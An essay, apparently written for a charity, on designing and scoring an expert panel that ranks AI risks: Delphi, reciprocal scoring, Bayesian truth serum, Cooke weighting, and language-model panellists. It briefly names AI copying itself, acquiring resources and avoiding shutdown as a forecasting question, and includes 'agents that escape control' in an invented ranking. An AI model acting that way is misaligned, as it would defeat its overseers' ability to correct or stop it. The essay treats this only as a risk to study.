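Company staff are the hardest group to assign a role on the panel. They know what unreleased models can do, and many forecasters dismissed a company's optimism about the Millennium Prize problems in 2025, but AI helped to solve two of them the next year. However, the ranking could help or hurt the firms these staff work for. The 2026 Delphi study let company staff rate risks like any other participant, though few took part. Organisers could instead limit them to answering questions during the panel's discussions, or only to submitting written evidence.

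It is probably best for company staff to send evidence, answer questions and fill in the ratings, while the organisers publish those ratings in a separate column that does not count towards the ranking. Readers then learn what the companies' employees think without having to trust it. A well-informed employee can still sway the other raters without having a vote, so panel members should record a private answer before they hear from the companies and another afterwards, and the organisers should publish both.

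### Paying for accuracy

Members should answer anonymously, so that employees can contradict their employers and junior researchers can contradict famous ones. But anonymity also means nobody has to defend a careless answer in public. Paying members for accuracy partly offsets this.

Paying panel members for accuracy is simple when the outcome will be known soon. For example, a member could estimate the probability that an AI agent will cause a confirmed loss of at least $1 billion by the end of 2028, and be paid more for a lower Brier score. Each member's payment should depend on their own accuracy, because a prize for only the best forecaster encourages members to give extreme answers in the hope of getting lucky.

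A good estimate of the danger in 2100 can't earn anyone a bonus in 2030. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying people to predict one another instead:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with good records and split them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Each forecaster answers the question, for example by giving the chance that AI will kill a million people by 2100.
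3. The organisers work out each team's median answer.
4. Each forecaster earns more the smaller the squared gap between their own answer and the other team's median.

If the other team's median is 4%, a forecaster who said 5% gets a penalty of 1 and one who said 10% gets a penalty of 36. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and reason well should do the same, because the correct answer is the one they are most likely to agree on.

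Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with one another could settle on an answer other than their best estimate. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They would win the prize if they all said zero, all said 100 million after a quick search, or all said 500 million after serious modelling. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the modelling, the other two have to do it as well to match that forecaster's answer.

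In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people, who forecast things such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group by random draw. On a scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. The accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group on a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast.

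The superforecasters were competing for an accuracy prize, so the people trying to match their forecasts were aiming at a good proxy for the truth. For this reason, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) considers the experiment closer to scoring against a proxy than to reciprocal scoring.

A second study used two real teams. In the summer of 2020, about two dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of American deaths from Covid-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but their combined median forecasts of deaths were too low. They forecast 280,000 deaths in 2020, when about 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 in 2021, when about 317,000 had died by late September. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than exactly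 what they believed.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for using reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another team's forecasts, on extreme dangers, where feedback on accuracy is slow. For AI, private information is a serious obstacle to this method. If a company employee knows that an unreleased model can design a dangerous virus, and the other team doesn't, she scores better by ignoring what she knows. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, but a company's secrets do not reach 50 people independently. Reciprocal scoring would also have penalised any Japanese respondent who knew in 1996 that cloning was close.

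### The Bayesian truth serum

Some of the panel's questions have no correct answer even in principle, such as which dangers concern a member most. For these, the organisers could use the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec published in 2004:

1. Each member answers a question, for example whether the concentration of power is among their top three concerns.
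2. Each member also predicts what share of the panel will give each answer.
3. An answer scores the logarithm of its actual share divided by its typical predicted share, so an answer that is more common than people expected earns points.
4. Members earn further points for predicting the shares accurately.

If 30% say yes and the typical prediction was 15%, "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 and "no" scores ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. The method relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who fears concentration of power will tend to expect that fear to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts, so the honest answer will also seem likely to score highest.

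*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the serum mainly by asking people which names and terms they recognised, some of which did not exist. People whose pay depended on the serum claimed to recognise fewer of the nonexistent items than others did. Karger and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Frank and others in which the serum made answers to online surveys more honest.

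Bayesian truth serum encourages honest answers, but it doesn't correct a specialist who sincerely overrates a danger. It also works badly in small groups, because in a group of 20, each person's answer changes the share choosing that answer by five percentage points. The charity could reasonably pay for accuracy on questions that will be resolved within three years, try reciprocal scoring on a few long-range ones, and use the serum only if the whole panel answers.

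### Wording the questions

Members should write down the dangers they fear before they see anyone else's list. The organisers then merge several hundred suggestions into perhaps 20, which gives them a lot of power over the result, so they should publish every suggestion and show what became of it. They should describe each danger by what it does. "Software that spreads by itself and disables hospitals" covers more possibilities than "AI-enabled ransomware". A broader description would similarly have helped British planners who prepared only for influenza.

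The final list also needs a catch-all entry for dangers that nobody has named, although members will probably rate it too low. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When they removed several of the main reasons, the share of failures that people assigned to "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. The organisers can test for this bias by hiding a few dangers from some members and checking whether those members rate the catch-all entry higher than the others do.

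Each danger then needs four separate questions:

- **Probability.** How likely is it to kill at least 10,000 people by the end of 2031? A separate version asks about losses of at least $100 billion.
- **Severity.** If it happens, how much harm will it do?
- **Tractability.** How far would an extra $100 million over five years reduce the expected harm?
- **Neglect.** How much do governments, companies and charities already spend on preventing it?

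The organisers should look up current spending themselves and show members the figures before asking them to judge tractability. Members' guesses about spending are still useful, because a member whose guess is wrong by a factor of ten may not know the field well.

Answers to the tractability question can confuse the effect of spending with the conditions that prompt it, a problem Karger and colleagues describe for pandemic policy. Forecasters asked how many people will die if the government orders everyone to wear masks may give a high figure, because governments order masks when an epidemic is bad. Similarly, a world that spends heavily on stopping AI attacks may already have suffered several. Members should therefore give one estimate assuming that the new spending starts immediately and everything else stays the same, and a second without the spending, so that the difference between the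 two reflects the effect of the money.

Specialists may still be too optimistic about what funding can achieve in their own field. An outside evaluator could estimate the cost of every programme using the same method. Astronomers now arrange this for telescopes.

The organisers should also split each group randomly in half and give each half a different wording of the questions. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, two ways of asking about the same milestone gave answers 17 years apart. Splitting the panel makes each average less precise, but it shows how much the ranking depends on the wording. If two risks swap places between the halves, the organisers should report them as tied.

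### Weighting people by test questions

The simplest way to combine the answers is to average them. Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field, to which the organisers already know the answers or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, below the middle figure half the time, and above the high figure 5% of the time.

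The accuracy score measures how well the results fit those percentages. The organisers calculate T = 2N Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, s is the actual share of answers in each of the four intervals and p is the expected share. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least that large by chance. An information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off.

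In this example, three experts answer ten test questions. Their patterns of answers are the same three that Hanea and Nane use, but the information scores are invented.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.415 | 52% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.390 | 48% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.003 | 0% |

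Expert A's T is 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.889), or 0.89, and a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly 83% of the time. Expert C was overconfident, since six of the ten true values fell outside C's stated ranges. Suppose the three experts put the chance that AI-assisted fraud will cost more than $50 billion in 2028 at 10%, 20% and 70%. The simple average of their estimates is 33%, but the average using Cooke's weights is 15%.

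Small differences in accuracy mean little. In Hanea and Nane's version, A and B give identical ranges, and B scores lower only because four of B's middle figures happen to be exactly right.

### Whether the weights help

Experts differ in accuracy. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 studies and found that only 133 of 516 experts reached an accuracy score of 0.05. They also shuffled answers among the members of each panel to see how much experts would differ by luck alone. If luck explained all the differences, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

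Cooke and colleagues set experts' weights using most of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they produced narrower ranges. Their accuracy was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. An earlier comparison had favoured Cooke's weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used Cooke's own formula to measure success, on the same questions that had set the weights.

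Critics doubt that a few test questions can identify the better experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's view that ten questions are not enough, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The weights given to experts based on their answers can also be very unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven experts' weights varied between zero and 100% depending on which three questions were left out.

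Test questions about AI are also often related, because many of the answers depend on how fast AI progresses in general. If progress suddenly speeds up, an expert can be wrong on ten benchmarks for a single reason. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found in simulations that related questions can make the usual calibration test reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should reject 5%. The paper also estimates that, in three real social science studies, 18 to 21 questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A panel on AI should therefore mix questions about benchmarks with questions on subjects such as fraud losses, court cases and company spending.

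Weighting panel members seems to help most when some of them perform very poorly. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) combined answers from several language models and found that simple averages were competitive when all the models were strong, but fragile when noisy ones were added.

Weighting experts equally is the safer choice for the main result of an AI risk ranking, with a performance-weighted version beside it. None of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed had later data on the quantities the experts were brought in to estimate, so nobody knows how well skill on the test questions carried over to those quantities. In their detailed example, on invasive species in the Great Lakes, performance weighting gave all the weight to two of the nine experts but hardly changed the central estimates. It mostly changed the width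 of the ranges, which matters less for a ranking.

### Discussion without a vote

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is designed to give a panel the benefits of discussion without the pressure to agree. Members first research a question alone and privately give their lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence in the range. They then see everyone's answers without names, and a facilitator leads a discussion to compare evidence and clear up misunderstandings. Afterwards each member privately answers again, and the organisers average the second answers.

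A persuasive speaker can still mislead other panelists, which is a reason to publish their first answers as well as their final ones. Hanea, McBride and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that researchers generally agree that structured groups reduce bias, but disagree about the best way to collect and combine experts' judgments.

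Discussion is less likely to help when members disagree about fundamentals. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to work out together what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, compared with 0.12% for the sceptics. Neither group changed its views much over weeks of argument.

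The participants then looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that would bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. The groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing and the definition of a catastrophe, and a funder can learn more from knowing that than from an average of 20% and 0.12%.

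### Language models as panel members

Language models could do some of this work much more cheaply. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had one model write an estimate with reasons in each of five expert roles, then had a mediator model summarise the answers before the next round. They tested panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded.

The panels predicted AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks with average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for a simple average of the other agents' scores. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates of how much AI would help people develop malware differed from one human panel's by an average of 5 points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

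The models did worse on distant questions. For one set of estimates of sea-level rise by 2050, both models' medians were about half the human median. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Across the benchmarks, the models' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

Five roles played by one model are not five independent experts. Before they saw any feedback, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, and the mediator's summary cut this to 0.5. The same role on different models still differed by 4.4 points. The close agreement comes largely from using one model, so it is less reassuring than similar agreement on a human panel might be. That model also comes from a company whose products the panel is judging.

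Models are more useful for testing the questionnaire than for voting. In a study of ransomware, the briefing said that 30% of victims paid and that those who did paid $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who paid, but four of the five model panellists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The models' written reasoning revealed the ambiguity, and clearer wording brought GPT-5.1's estimate to within 6% of the human median. The charity could find many such faults in an afternoon, before its experts answer the questionnaire.

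### Publishing and rescoring

The published ranking should show the full spread of answers to each question. Members who hold an unusual view should explain it in their own words if at least a tenth of the panel shares it. Organisers of large Delphi surveys have seldom collected such explanations.

Each danger also needs two or three dated indicators, with members' probability estimates for each. For hacking, one might be "by 31 December 2028, a government or court attributes the failure of a national payment system for at least 24 hours to an AI agent". Questions are good candidates if sceptics and worried members agree that the answers would change their minds. A danger may grow without triggering its indicators, and a successful defence can make a sound warning look wrong, so the organisers should also record how governments and companies respond.

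Someone other than the organisers should score the list on a fixed date, such as 1 March 2029, using money the charity sets aside at the start. Otherwise the people who drew up the list will decide whether and when to check it.

### An invented ranking of four risks

The figures in this example are invented. A panel estimates how likely each danger is to occur by the end of 2031 and how much harm it would do, with deaths converted into money.

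| Risk | Chance | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered virus | 5% | $2,000 billion | $100 billion | 1 |
| Attack on power grids | 20% | $300 billion | $60 billion | 2 |
| Agents that escape control | 4% | $1,000 billion | $40 billion | 3 |
| Mass fraud | 80% | $25 billion | $20 billion | 4 |

The panel then estimates how much of each expected harm an extra $100 million would prevent. It gives equal weight to insiders, who work on the risk in question, and outsiders.

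| Risk | Insiders | Outsiders | Average | Harm prevented | Rank | Harm prevented, outsiders only | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered virus | 1% | 1% | 1% | $1.0 billion | 4 | $1.0 billion | 3 |
| Attack on power grids | 3% | 3% | 3% | $1.8 billion | 2 | $1.8 billion | 1 |
| Agents that escape control | 10% | 2% | 6% | $2.4 billion | 1 | $0.8 billion | 4 |
| Mass fraud | 8% | 6% | 7% | $1.4 billion | 3 | $1.2 billion | 2 |

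Adding tractability moves the engineered virus from first place to last and puts escaping agents first. Removing the insiders' ratings then moves escaping agents to last, even though nobody has changed their view of the danger. This change comes entirely from a disagreement about whether $100 million would prevent 10% of the harm or 2%.

The charity can't tell from the table which group is right. It could fund power grid protection, which ranks first or second in every version. It could also ask the people who work on controlling agents to show an outside evaluator why they expect five times as much from the money as everyone else does.
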